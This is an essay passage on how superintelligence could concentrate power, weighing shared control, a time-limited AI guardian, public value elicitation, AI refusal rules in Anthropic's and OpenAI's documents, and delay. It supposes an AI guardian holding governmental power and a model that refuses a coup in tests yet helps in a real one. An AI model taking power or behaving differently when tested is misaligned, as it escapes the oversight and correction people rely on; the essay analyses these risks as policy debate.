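Sharing powerful AI among many people has its own dangers. The LessWrong researcher feared a world in which many people own it, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, describes commercial competition as helping to prevent a concentration of power. Both can be right, because a few systems under joint supervision might stop any one owner from ruling, but a hundred private ones would give the most aggressive owner more opportunities.

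In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one participant suggested that people could let one another's AIs scan their computers for work on weapons of mass destruction. The AIs would report only findings that reached an agreed threshold, so people could keep most of their privacy. The participant thought the hard part would be getting enough people to adopt the system in time, and hoped that AI could explain the terms to billions of people individually.

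The same participant imagined an AI guardian that would act as a branch of a world government for a fixed term, after which humanity could replace it or end the arrangement. When asked, an older Claude model said it would be extremely hesitant to take power and would want to hand it back. Many human dictators have said the same, so this answer offers limited reassurance. Another participant thought a guardian that didn't keep learning would be safer, because holding power couldn't change it. Even with such a guardian, someone would need to be able to force it from power.

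A more democratic approach is to ask the public what values an AI should have. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, asked 500 people chosen to represent the United States how a chatbot should respond to requests such as one for advice about abortion. Republicans and Democrats came to agree on the values it should use, although they still disagreed about abortion itself. About 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% gained substantial respect for people on the other side.

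It is easier to agree on how a chatbot should give advice than on what a superintelligence should do. A sceptic on LessWrong doubted that politicians and billionaires would accept such a scheme, and was not sure the public deserved more trust. The sceptic, who is bisexual and remembers the 1980s, thought voters might once have approved of "curing" gay and transgender people by rewriting their minds. A majority with superintelligence could do that to a minority as easily as a single ruler could, so shared control protects minorities only if there are limits on what the majority can do.

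### AI that refuses

A superintelligence that obeyed its owner in most things could still refuse to help anyone seize power. Two leading developers have written rules with some of this effect. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its AI to have, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should likewise "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The legal essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls this active encouragement of refusal the document's most striking feature.

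OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. The rules in its *Model Spec* (2025) come first, followed by instructions from the company, developers who build on its models, and users. The Spec's "red lines" require humanity to stay "in control of how AI is used and how AI behaviors are shaped". They also forbid using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the red lines did not change. The new version warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

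Under these rules, an ordinary user who wanted to ban political parties should get no help. But if the bus driver had sole control, she could rewrite the rules and retrain the AI. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend, but notes that the document doesn't settle who may change it or who must approve the change. Until somebody settles this, the rules offer much better protection against customers than against the people who run the company.

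A commenter on LessWrong noted that people can easily retrain an openly available model to drop its values and simply obey, with little loss of ability. A thief could do the same to a stolen model, just as easily. Alignment training also often fails to carry over to unfamiliar situations, so a model that refuses to help with a coup in a test might still help with a real one.

OpenAI does not want its models to rely more on their own conscience, and writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its reason is that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for very many people.

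It would sometimes be hard for an AI to judge what counts as "illegitimate". Suppose a president claims that an election was fraudulent and asks an AI to help her stay in office for sixty days while the courts investigate. Her opponent asks it to help remove her. Refusing both would favour whoever already controls the army, but it would still be much less dangerous than choosing a side and fighting for it. An AI can refuse without taking control, just as a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without taking command of the barracks, and people can still correct an AI that only refuses.

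People who can correct a misguided AI could corrupt a good one in the same way. The AI's refusals therefore protect the public only while several people with different interests control its training.

### Waiting

The sceptic who distrusted voters had even less faith in the powerful people likely to control a superintelligence, and would rather face a paperclip-maximising AI than live under them. But the sceptic's first choice was to build no superintelligence at all, or at least to delay it. The sceptic compared the situation to a diagnosis of terminal cancer, in which a remission of several years would be immensely valuable. So even people who reject the comparative claim may not want a misaligned AI to win.

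In a November 2026 statement, OpenAI said it wants to keep building smarter AI but also "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Delay is hard to organise for three reasons given in the forum argument against intent alignment. It is difficult to say which AI research should stop, enforcement would be intrusive, and developers in other countries might carry on. If they did, the countries that stopped would lose influence over how the technology developed.

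Even an unreliable delay can be worth trying. Shared control was valued at 40 above, and one person's rule at 5. If every other outcome is worth nothing, someone who could build an AI today that obeys one person should wait if waiting has more than a one-in-eight chance of leading to shared control. A person who cares mainly about people now alive would need better odds, because around 60 million people die each year and even a dictator's superintelligence might save many of them.

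Waiting also gives thieves more time to steal a company's models. One participant in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* warned that a company too cautious to use its strongest models for AI research might still fail to guard the files that contain them.
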